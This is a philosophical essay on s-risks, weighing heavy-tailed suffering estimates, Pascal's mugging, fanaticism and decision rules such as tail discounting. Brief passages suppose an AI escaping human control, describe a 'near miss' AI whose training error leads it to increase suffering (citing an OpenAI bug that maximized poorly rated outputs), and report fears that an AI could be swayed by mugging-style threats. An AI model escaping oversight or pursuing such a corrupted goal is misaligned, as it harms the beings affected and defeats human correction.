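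Limiting how bad an outcome can be greatly changes the mean. If the worst possible outcome is 10 orders of magnitude above the median, the mean is about 10^7 times the median. With a limit of 15 orders it is about 10^10 times the median, and with 20 orders about 10^12. The median hardly changes in any of these cases. An estimate of expected suffering built this way therefore mostly reflects the assumed upper limit, which is the part with the least evidence. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should state the limit they used.

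### Wars, disasters and crime

Nobody can observe the distribution of future suffering, so Baumann looks at how other bad things are distributed. Wars are his best evidence for heavy tails. Researchers have found that casualties per war roughly follow a Pareto distribution, so he finds it plausible, though not completely obvious, that people should focus on preventing the worst wars. Researchers often model the damage from natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions too. It seems right to focus on severe disasters, but people rarely prepare for extremely severe ones, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. He finds it unclear whether the worst crimes cause most of the harm from crime. Police forces spend a significant part of their budgets on the worst crimes, but not all of it.

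He concludes that common sense moderately supports a focus on worst cases. The evidence about wars and disasters seems much stronger than the evidence about how people respond to them. People may ignore extreme earthquakes because the expected harm is small, or because they find it hard to think about things that have never happened. In the second case, their behavior would be better evidence about human psychology than about where the harm lies.

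Future suffering could also differ from these examples because most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, which leaves a lot of room for far worse outcomes. Baumann replies that the casualties of possible wars also span many orders of magnitude. S-risk researchers can describe specific ways extreme suffering could arise, such as one powerful agent threatening to cause it to extort another, but Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. He adds that people can tell equally detailed stories about a third world war. He accepts that models of future suffering are more uncertain than models of war, but he can't tell whether this strengthens or weakens the case for focusing on the worst outcomes.

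Baumann considers current human-caused suffering the closest comparison, and thinks it doesn't really support his hypothesis. Industrial fishing, insect farming and incidental harm to animals could cause suffering comparable to that from factory farming, which people often call by far the largest source. This comparison is about how suffering divides among sources, while the hypothesis is about how it divides among possible futures. Baumann expects the two to be closely related, because the present was once only one possible future.

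### Many sources in one tail

For strategy, it matters whether expected suffering comes from a few sources or is only concentrated in a few futures. The beginner's guide to s-risks justifies focusing on worst cases partly by claiming that a relatively small set of factors, which people today can influence, causes much of expected future suffering. It contrasts this with mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no single root cause, someone who wants to reduce them may have to choose among many separate treatments. The same could be true of s-risks even if the distribution of future suffering has a heavy tail, because the worst futures could have many separate causes.

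In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding compares the distribution of suffering across possible futures to the distributions of income and wealth. In the United States, the top 1% of earners received only about 6% of all income in 2019, and the top 20% received about half. Wealth was more concentrated, with the richest 1% holding 35% in 2007. But those roughly three million people made their money in many different industries, and the worst 1% of futures could be just as varied.

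Vinding's most extreme example is the frequency of words. In the Brown Corpus, a large collection of American English texts, "the" makes up about 7% of all words and "of" about 3.5%. Half of the text consists of 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary. This distribution easily passes Baumann's test of more than half in the top 1%. But if suffering were distributed the same way, half of it would come from 135 different sources, and a person who tried to prevent them all would not have a narrow focus in any ordinary sense. Vinding therefore accepts that people should pay less attention to the mildest sources, but not that they should concentrate on a few specific scenarios.

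He adds that even the worst few percent may not be the best target. If the worst 1% of outcomes hold 35% of expected suffering, a strategy that cuts suffering in those outcomes by 10% removes 3.5% of the total. A broader strategy that cuts suffering everywhere by 4% removes more, although it does less than half as much in the worst outcomes. If the worst 1% hold 97%, the narrow strategy removes 9.7%, and a broad one can only compete if it works nearly as well in the worst outcomes. So the concentration of suffering in the worst outcomes matters more than Vinding's argument might suggest, though he is right that it doesn't settle which outcomes to target.

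His other argument is that people may misidentify the worst sources of suffering. He compares choosing a priority to drawing one of a hundred tickets and hoping for the longest. If the choice rests mostly on speculation, the worst source could easily be one that nobody considers important yet, or one that nobody has thought of. He also suspects that people tend to put all their weight on the hypothesis they find most plausible, which makes a narrow focus feel more justified than it is. Baumann agrees that someone can believe extreme outcomes dominate and still prefer robust strategies, because the scenarios people have described may not be the ones that matter. He credits Vinding for this point in a footnote.

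### When the expected value doesn't exist

Everything so far assumes that there is a total amount of expected suffering to divide up. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that there may not be one. Wilkinson starts with three claims that many longtermists accept: a life counts the same whenever it occurs, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. If the expected value of the future is undefined, these claims imply that no action is ever better than any other.

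He assumes that every possible outcome has a finite value, so the trouble doesn't come from infinite heavens or hells. It can arise in a simple coin game, known as the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the payoff is 2^*n*/*n*, which is a gain if *n* is odd and a loss if *n* is even. The probability of needing *n* tosses is 1/2^*n*, so the expected value is

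1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The series adds up to about 0.69 in this order. But adding the same terms in a different order can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any gamble that includes even a tiny chance of playing it.

Wilkinson accepts that it may be reasonable to dismiss the coin game as something that will never happen, so he relies mainly on a model of the distant future. In the model, life spreads through space in clusters, and the expansion of the universe eventually isolates them from one another, so a disaster in one can't reach the rest. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. The total value of the future is proportional to the sum of the clusters' lifetimes, and the average year is equally likely to be good or bad.

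The resulting distribution has very heavy tails. He approximates it with a simpler one, the Aquila game, whose probability density at value *v* is *a*/(*b* + |*v*|√|*v*|) for positive constants *a* and *b*. In this distribution, a total at least 100 times as large is only about 10 times less likely, so larger futures contribute more to the expected value. The good half contributes plus infinity and the bad half minus infinity, which leaves the expected value undefined. Someone who counts only suffering gets an infinite total from the bad half, so Baumann's formula would require them to divide by infinity.

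One objection is that physics may forbid endless growth. Wilkinson replies that the model gives no probability to an infinite future, and that nobody knows enough to rule the model out completely. Any credence above zero in something like it makes the overall expected value undefined. Another objection is that a single disaster might be able to strike every cluster at once, but the possibility that none can is enough to keep the expected value undefined. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the distribution leans to one side but its tails are just as heavy. The reply to the physics objection is the most debatable, because it makes the evaluation of every ordinary choice depend on a credence that could be one in a trillion. A firm upper limit on growth would give the future a defined expected value, but the limit would largely determine that value, as in the four-factor example.

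One way out is to adopt a decision theory that gives extreme outcomes less weight. Wilkinson thinks this works but prefers to keep the spirit of expected value, using what he calls Invariant Value Theory. Take all possible outcomes in order from worst to best, and cut off the same small fraction of probability, ε, at each end. What remains has an ordinary finite sum. Then make ε smaller and smaller, and see whether the sum approaches a limit:

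IV = lim (ε → 0) ∫ *v*(*P*) d*P*, from ε to 1 − ε,

where *v*(*P*) is the value of the outcome a fraction *P* of the way along the order. The Aquila game is symmetric around zero, so its good and bad halves cancel at every step and its value is 0. To compare two options, he applies the same procedure to the difference between them at each point in the order. If one option adds a saved life to every possible future and changes nothing else, the difference is always that one life, and saving it is better.

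Wilkinson discusses two objections to the repair. The first is that it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should never change which of them is better. He answers that no theory for such cases can keep Independence without giving up some other very plausible principle. The second is that cutting equal amounts from both ends may look arbitrary. He answers that no other way of cutting always values a symmetric gamble at its center, which seems convincing to anyone who already finds expected value attractive. He grants that even this theory might fail for more complicated models of the future.

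The repair implies that if the future resembles a version of the Aquila game that leans towards good outcomes, any increase in the probability that future lives go well is better than any finite improvement to present lives. He calls this consequence "perhaps surprising and counterintuitive", and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will imply the same.

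## Is acting on s-risk estimates a case of fanaticism?

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any ordinary good, however small the probability gets. Someone who reasons this way can be argued into nearly anything. Work on s-risks is an obvious target for this criticism, but whether the criticism is fair depends on which probability the critic has in mind. The chance that an s-risk happens may be quite different from the chance that a particular person or grant prevents it.

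### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post about how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you give him five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Your credence in the threat is surely tiny, but it would have to be absurdly small to offset that many deaths, so someone who maximizes expected value pays.

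A natural answer is that bigger threats are less believable, but Yudkowsky doubted that their probability falls fast enough to offset the larger number of victims. Under a formal version of Occam's razor that he considered, the probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Adding an arrow to a number written in up-arrow notation takes only a few extra bits, so the probability drops by a small factor while the number of victims grows enormously. He worried that an AI that reasoned this way would let such threats override everything else, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

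Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten times his money back, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, so his wealth no longer limits what he can offer. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 days minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

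Pascal's mistake may be to assign the same probability to promises of every size. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a reply that avoids this by assuming that the chance of anyone having the power to affect 10^*n* people is about 1 in 10^*n*. The mugger then gains nothing by promising more. But the same assumption would apply to someone who hopes to protect 10^25 future beings from an s-risk, so a person who uses it against the mugger would need a reason to drop it when she considers the far future.

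*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) describes a mugging that involves no magic. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and says that buying him a pint will save humanity. He claims that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery that makes the beer also runs a vaccine laboratory, which needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million, so the joint probability is one in a quadrillion. But published estimates suggest that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

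Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early for some other reason. He puts the chance at 99%, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. The mugger replies that this is still a lot for £2, since a life lasts about 20,000 days, and Pascal buys the pint. (The mugger says the pint is worth 200 days, but a tenth of 20,000 is 2,000.)

The mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. Driving to one grocery store makes Pascal slightly more likely to crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other store's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a reckless mood, and proposes to treat the two risks as equal. The mugger points out that they almost certainly aren't exactly equal, and that the smallest difference is enough to determine where an expected value maximizer should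 shop. Yudkowsky makes the same point about magical threats.

In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel said that worrying about s-risks is "not Pascal's wager", the argument for obeying religious commands in case hell exists. He argued that the wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen set of scriptures and gives no good reason to think its hell is more probable than a rival one. Concern about s-risks, he said, draws on scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works. Daniel seems right about where the estimates come from, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because Balfour's mugger also cites respectable research. The mugger's figures for the future population are reasonable, but the link he draws between the pint and the future is absurd. S-risk researchers therefore need good reasons to think both that s-risks are possible and that their work would make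 some difference to them.

### What fanaticism means

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines the term exactly. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε > 0, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* large enough that the risky option below is better than the safe one:

- *L*(risky) gives value *V* with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.
- *L*(safe) gives value *v* with certainty.

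His main example is a choice between two charities. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria if it receives $2,000. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and there is a minuscule chance that the same $2,000 will lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, expected value theory favors the research, at least if the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it. The definition of fanaticism doesn't require infinite value, so denying that infinite value is possible doesn't avoid the problem.

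Wilkinson notes that the definition also covers choices in which every possible outcome contains enormous suffering, since only the differences between the outcomes matter. If an s-risk will certainly happen unless someone stops it, 0 can stand for the future with the s-risk, *V* for the future without it, and *v* for the future with the s-risk and one small good deed added.

Fanaticism means being willing to gamble at any probability of success, however small, if the stakes are high enough. Someone who takes a gamble with a 1 in 10 million chance of success isn't necessarily a fanatic, because she might refuse a similar gamble at 1 in 10^20 whatever the stakes. Working on s-risks therefore can't show that a person is a fanatic, although her reasons for doing it might.

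Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, distinguishes a positive form, which is roughly Wilkinson's, from a negative form that fits s-risks more naturally. Negative Fanaticism is the claim that for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* so large that it is better to suffer *x* for sure than to face *y* with probability *p*. Russell illustrates accepting a sure loss to reduce a risk with Kayla, who has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday party in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. She is giving up something important, probably for nothing, but most people would think her choice sensible. Negative Fanaticism implies that she should accept a sure loss of any finite size to avoid even a tiny chance of a disaster, if the disaster is bad enough.

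Russell thinks it natural, though not logically inevitable, that fanaticism about creating heavens and fanaticism about avoiding hells go together. People who care a lot about suffering could easily have only the second. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, it is common to think that each extra miserable life is equally bad however many there already are, while each extra happy life matters less as their number grows. If the value of happiness levels off and the badness of suffering doesn't, expected value reasoning could lead to fanaticism about avoiding hells but not about creating heavens.

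### Two probabilities

Negative Fanaticism concerns accepting a sure loss to remove a risk entirely, but nobody can remove s-risks entirely. The choice is whether to accept some loss to make an s-risk slightly less likely. Suppose an s-risk has a 1% chance of happening, and a field of 100 people reduces that chance by a thousandth, to 0.999%. The difference is 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million per person. The chance that a given person makes the difference is therefore 100,000 times smaller than the chance that the scenario happens.

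The table shows how this chance changes with the two guesses behind it. Baumann's minimum estimate of the risk is 0.1%, according to Rozas's review of his book. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a field can remove.

| Chance of the s-risk | Share of it the field removes | Chance the field makes the difference | Chance per person, with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | a hundredth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
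| 1% | a thousandth | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | a thousandth | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | a millionth | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The last column gives the average chance per person, and a newcomer's is probably lower. If each doubling of the field produces the same amount of progress, starting from one person, the hundredth person's chance in the second row is about 1 in 46 million.

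One writer on an effective altruism forum argues that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging, because people act on such risks all the time. Airlines train pilots in simulators for engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 flight hours and causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers search for asteroids big enough to wipe out humanity, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. A single vote in an election with 10 million voters has perhaps a 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million chance of deciding it, and few people consider voting irrational for that reason.

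In the example, one person's chance of 1 in 10 million is about the same as a voter's chance of deciding a large election. That is ten times below the one-in-a-million threshold, while the chance for the field as a whole is ten times above it. It would be odd if each of the 100 people had a good reason not to join when all of them agreed that the field should exist. The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes this complaint about people who dismiss AI safety work because no individual is likely to prevent a catastrophe.

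Changing the period raises the same problem. An EA Forum post notes that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, so a cutoff between those two figures would include or exclude the same risk depending on the period used. The post estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did it every day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of injury, so looking both ways is clearly worthwhile as a habit even if no single glance seems to matter. Almost any job would look pointless if judged one day at a time, so the natural unit for s-risk work is probably a career for an individual and the whole field for a funder deciding whether it should exist.

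The forum writer suggests counting a risk as large enough if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. The result depends heavily on which divisions count as reasonable. If ten billion people each bought a pint for a different mugger, and each mugger had an independent one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the chance that at least one pint saved humanity would be 1 in 100,000. That matches the chance for the whole s-risk field in the example, but it is a poor argument for buying the pints because the independence assumption is unrealistic. Muggers' stories are mostly made up for the same reason, so if one is false, the others probably are too.

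The comparison with aviation also has a weakness, because airlines can count engine failures. One forum commenter proposes that a small probability is suspect only if it lacks good evidence and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On this view, a well-supported one-in-a-trillion chance of deflecting an asteroid would be worth taking at face value. The s-risk figures in the table fail this test, because neither the 1% nor the thousandth comes from data. If the field actually removes a millionth of the risk rather than a thousandth, each person's chance is 1 in 10 billion. The original writer would rather lower a doubtful estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then treat the result like any other number.

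*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* puts the limit much higher and advises thinking twice before dismissing any risk above about 1 in 10,000. Its main example is insect suffering, which it contends is too important to ignore even at a 10% credence that insects feel intense pain. It says this isn't a Pascal's mugging because about 10^18 insects really exist, whereas the mugger's reward is purely theoretical. By that standard, s-risks fall somewhere in between. Their victims don't exist yet and may never, but there are much better reasons to think they could than a mugger's word.

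A better test of whether someone's reasoning is fanatical is to lower the probability and see whether her conclusion changes. Suppose that instead of joining the field she could certainly spare 1,000 beings the same kind of suffering. A 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the s-risk is better in expectation if the s-risk would affect more than 10 billion beings. Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk has 10^25 unhappy beings, so expected value favors the s-risk work until her chance of success falls below 1 in 10^22. If she would keep choosing the s-risk work down to that probability, she is relying on something close to Fanaticism, even if her actual chance is 1 in 10 million. If she would stop at one in a billion, she isn't, but she has to show that her chance is above one in a billion, and she can't do that by pointing to the size of the stakes.

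### How likely the scenarios are

Published opinions about the probability of s-risks conflict less than they seem to. Daniel claims that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide says that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. Both claims could be true, because Daniel was talking about s-risks in general and used the history-based threshold, which includes many milder futures.

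Daniel argues that s-risks require only artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, which people who worry about AI already take seriously. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks. This seems too quick, because each extra condition lowers the probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI escapes human control, a 50% chance that the programs it then runs can feel anything, and a 20% chance that very many of them suffer badly. The chance of an s-risk by this route is then 0.5%, a tenth of the chance of losing control. Whether a tenth counts as "not much more unlikely" is a matter of judgment. S-risks could also arise without losing control of AI, which would raise the total.

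As noted above, Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats of extreme suffering on a large scale, but he doesn't think this makes s-risks as a whole negligible. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) argues that dismissing s-risks requires high confidence that their probability is negligible, and that such confidence is hard to justify.

This argument could be made for almost any claim. Bostrom's mugger uses it when he tells Pascal that everyone is fallible and teases him for being so sure he can tell a liar from an honest man. General humility can justify a probability above zero, but not above one in a million. To justify a higher probability, people need specific reasons to expect s-risks, and most of the reasons they give are that an s-risk could happen in many ways or that similar harms have happened before.

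### Many separate pathways

The argument that many unlikely scenarios can add up to an appreciable risk depends on how independent those scenarios are. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* treats them as independent. Even if digital minds are impossible, people could still expand animal farming enormously or live under a permanent, cruel dictatorship.

Suppose there are ten routes to an s-risk, each with a probability of 0.5%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. If they always happen together or not at all, it is 0.5%. The real figure depends on how much the routes have in common, which is probably a good deal. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives better technology and larger populations as two reasons to worry, and both would make most of the routes more likely. Most of the routes also require that civilization survive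 and spread, and that people continue to care little about beings unlike themselves.

Shared conditions make much difference only if they are quite unlikely to hold. Suppose all ten routes require the same condition, which has a 10% chance of holding, and that each route then has an independent 5% chance. Each route still has an overall probability of 0.5%, and the chance of at least one is 4.0%, not much below the independent case. If the shared condition has only a 1% chance but each route then has an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one is about 1%. With ten routes, this chance must be between 0.5% and 5%, so correlation can change it by a factor of ten at most, while errors in the 0.5% estimate could change it by far more.

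Baumann may be right that unforeseen scenarios could make up much of the total, but the same reasoning applies to any sufficiently broad kind of future. A future with astronomical happiness, for example, could also come about in ways that nobody has imagined.

Having many separate routes also makes an s-risk harder to prevent because, as the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, every route must be blocked. If the routes are independent, completely closing one of the ten would lower the total probability only from 4.9% to 4.4%. If they share a condition, the total is lower, but preventing that condition would close all of them. The argument from many pathways therefore supports a higher probability for the scenario, but not a higher chance that a particular project succeeds.

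### No precedent and few sadists

S-risk researchers have replies to the two general reasons for thinking s-risks very improbable, which are that direct evidence is lacking and that few agents want to cause suffering.

Daniel responds to the lack of precedent by arguing that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate events that have never happened. This bias is real, but vivid stories can make people overestimate instead. Daniel opens his talk with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman by making her experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. He says this exact scenario is virtually certain not to happen but represents a broader class of plausible ones. Listeners may still remember the story more clearly than the caveat. People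 are also bad at telling small probabilities apart. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that only the scale of s-risks would be new. All three of Baumann's types have smaller precedents, such as tyranny, factory farming and the suffering of wild animals. Technology has also made previously unimaginable harms possible, such as the destruction of a city in seconds in the twentieth century. This shows that the strangeness of a scenario is weak evidence against it, but most strange predictions about the future have been wrong, so strangeness isn't much evidence in favor either.

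S-risks could arise even if few people want to cause suffering. Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose goal is to create suffering, or to make large numbers of suffering AIs on purpose, but he thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the problem. The first sentient AIs might be unable to communicate, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. A powerful AI might run sentient simulations, as in Baumann's example of an incidental s-risk. Two sides in a conflict can cause suffering that neither wants. In slavery, one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's historical examples, slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labor rather than suffering, and they permitted the suffering because they gave little moral weight to the people they enslaved.

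The few agents who do want others to suffer may also have more influence than their numbers suggest. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites evidence that sadism correlates with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, which might help sadistic people gain power. Many ordinary people also want wrongdoers to suffer more than deterrence requires. Most goals that an AI could have are indifferent to suffering, but if its designers train it to care about suffering and make a small mistake, it could end up trying to increase it, which the Center calls a near miss. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI had a similar effect on a small scale, leading a language model to maximize the outputs that people had rated poorly. A near miss would lead to an s-risk only if the AI were very powerful and nobody corrected the error, so it is hard to say whether this adds much to the total.

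Optimism about people may be the best reason to expect a low probability of s-risks. Baumann considers the argument that humans care at least a little about suffering and that better technology will make it cheaper to avoid. He grants that the argument has some merit, but replies that people usually choose the most economical solution whether or not it hurts anyone, as they did with factory farming. The argument also doesn't rule out suffering from malice or escalating conflict. Even if the share of beings who suffer falls, the number could rise, because there may be far more beings in total.

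Much of this depends on factory farming, which makes incidental s-risks more plausible. But it also suggests that they would be hard to prevent, since the number of animals killed each year rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020 even though many people campaigned against factory farming. Anyone who cites it as evidence that s-risks are fairly likely should probably also lower their estimate of what 100 people can do about them.

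## Which decision rules avoid fanaticism, and what do they imply for s-risks?

Someone who would give up on s-risk work if her chance of success fell below one in a billion needs a decision rule that explains why she stops there. Philosophers have proposed several, but each has awkward consequences in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every possible rule has at least one of three unattractive properties.

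### A chain of good trades

You can save ten lives for certain, but someone offers you a 99% chance of saving 100 instead, then about a 98% chance of saving 1,000. Each further offer multiplies the number of lives by ten and cuts the probability by 1% of its current value. Every trade looks good on its own. But after 1,000 trades you have about a 4 in 100,000 chance (0.99^1000) of saving 10^1001 lives, and the original ten people will almost certainly die. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the devil makes the offers to a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. Each trade cuts the probability by 0.1%, and after 50,000 trades the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

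A rule that recommends the whole chain of trades is reckless, which is roughly what Wilkinson means by fanatical. A rule is timid if at some point it forbids giving up a tiny amount of probability, however large the finite increase in payoff. The only other alternative is to deny transitivity, which requires any option that beats a second one to beat everything the second one beats as well. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do this, though they think their argument is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously. Denying transitivity would be especially awkward for cause prioritization, because a ranking of problems might then have no top-ranked problem.

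The same chain of comparisons applies to suffering. A 99% chance that 10,000 beings suffer seems worse than a certainty that 1,000 do, and each further step makes the suffering slightly less likely but much larger in scale. Someone who judges each step worse than the last must accept the certain suffering of 1,000 beings to avoid a tiny chance of vast suffering.

Nobody who works on s-risks gets offers as good as these, though. Suppose the choice is between sparing 1,000 beings for certain and a 1 in 10 million chance of sparing 10^25, the number in Althaus and Gloor's example. If each step cuts the probability by 1%, it takes about 1,600 steps to get from the first option to the second, and each step increases the number of beings by only about 3%. Expected value still favors every step, but timidity means refusing even an unlimited increase, so a person can turn down 3% more beings for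 a 1% lower chance without being timid. The trilemma is a problem for anyone who wants a complete theory, but it doesn't show that declining to work on s-risks is unreasonable at the stakes people discuss.

### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues, without assuming expected value theory, that people should accept fanaticism. He starts with a chain of trades like the one above, but grants that someone could refuse one of the trades and consider that a minor drawback.

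He next argues that rejecting fanaticism creates another problem. Multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same number seems like it shouldn't change which gamble is better. If value is a total of good and bad lives, each extra life counts as much as the last. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept abrupt jumps, where a tiny change in probability matters more than any change in payoff. Capping value violates the principle, and ignoring small probabilities creates the jumps.

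The argument he relies on most concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose you think that a tiny chance ε of an enormous value *V* is no better than a sure value *v*. Now add the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which is the same whichever option you choose. You don't know this value, so call it *B* and treat it as random. For any level *u* below *V*, the chance that the total reaches at least *u* is:

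- P(*B* ≥ *u* − *v*) if you take the sure value
- about ε + (1 − ε) × P(*B* ≥ *u*) if you take the gamble

The sure value makes the difference to reaching a total of *u* only if *B* falls between *u* − *v* and *u*. The gamble comes out ahead if the chance of this is at most ε times the chance that *B* falls below that range. Some heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition for every *u*, including a Cauchy distribution (a bell-like curve with very fat tails) whose scale is at least *v*/ε. If *V* is also large enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every possible total. It would be very odd to call it worse, so you have to prefer it even though you rejected it when Egypt was left out.

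Your choice therefore depends on how uncertain you are about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds this absurd, and adds a variation set in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about. You know that if years of research told you exactly what happened there, you would reject the gamble whatever you learned. But until you do that research, you must prefer the gamble.

Ancient Egypt may not cause much trouble, because people know roughly how many Egyptians there were, and Wilkinson accepts that this could rule out the awkward distributions. But he also reports Christian Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets in the universe is spread widely enough to favor many gambles with probabilities of one in a billion or more, and probably much lower ones. One person's 1 in 10 million chance of preventing an s-risk is well above that threshold.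 If the sure alternative is sparing 1,000 beings, the scale of the background uncertainty has to be about 10 billion beings for the argument to favor the gamble, which is small on a cosmic scale. Someone who judges outcomes by their totals could therefore have to favor s-risk work without accepting expected value theory. The argument doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the difference she makes, because the background is the same whatever she does and drops out of the comparison.

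The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximizing expected value is a good policy only over many repetitions, and that people live only once. Wilkinson replies that how the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so even unlikely gambles eventually succeed. This reply is less convincing for s-risks, because a hundred people trying to prevent the same s-risk are largely betting on the same event. Their successes and failures won't average out as independent gambles would.

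Accepting fanaticism also creates problems. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble that a reckless person must prefer to every one of its possible outcomes. For any payoff, she prefers a 1/2 chance of some much larger second payoff to getting the first for sure, a 1/4 chance of some still larger third payoff to getting the second for sure, and so on. The gamble offers the second payoff with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. Each payoff she could win is therefore worse, to her, than the gamble's chance of the next one.

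Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. So any chance of endless torment, however small, outweighs every finite s-risk. Estimates of how many beings might suffer would then matter much less than whether a project changes the probability of endless torment. Beckstead and Thomas think the practical effect may be limited, since the infinite possibilities might cancel out, or the best way to deal with them might be to leave behind a flourishing civilization. Even then, someone's main reason for preventing an ordinary disaster would, strangely, be its effect on infinite outcomes.

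### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested. Nicholas Smith defends a version of this idea by arguing that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a sensible norm must let people ignore an outcome whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new norm would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, until they may ignore everything.

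It's also unclear how small a probability must be to be ignored. The limits suggested in the debate over Pascal's mugging were about one in a million and 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example, the chance that the s-risk field makes a difference could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a threshold rule doesn't prevent fanaticism about probabilities just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, any sure good is still worse than a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good. So the rule might require almost any sacrifice for s-risk work, or none, depending on a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

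The rule also depends on how finely people divide the possible outcomes. Suppose an s-risk has a 1% chance of occurring, and a researcher divides it into 20,000 scenarios with a probability of one in 2 million each. A threshold of one in a million then removes every scenario, and so the whole risk, even though its total probability is still 1%. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same objection using a year of happy life, which someone could describe as a trillion slightly different possible years.

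Their own repair, which they call tail discounting, avoids this problem. Arrange the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best, and set aside the extreme outcomes at each end, those with a total probability of no more than ε. Compare options by the expected value of what remains, and use the extremes only to break ties. (Wilkinson's method for futures with no defined expected value also cuts off both ends, but he then shrinks the cut towards nothing.)

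This version can still support s-risk work. If ε is 1 in 100,000, an s-risk with a 1% chance is not in the discarded tail, so reducing its probability from 1% to 0.999% counts in full, even though the reduction is only 1 in 100,000 and each person's share of it is 1 in 10 million. Applying the same threshold to the probability of making a difference, rather than to the probability of the outcome, would eliminate the case for this work. People who talk about ignoring small probabilities often don't specify which probability they mean.

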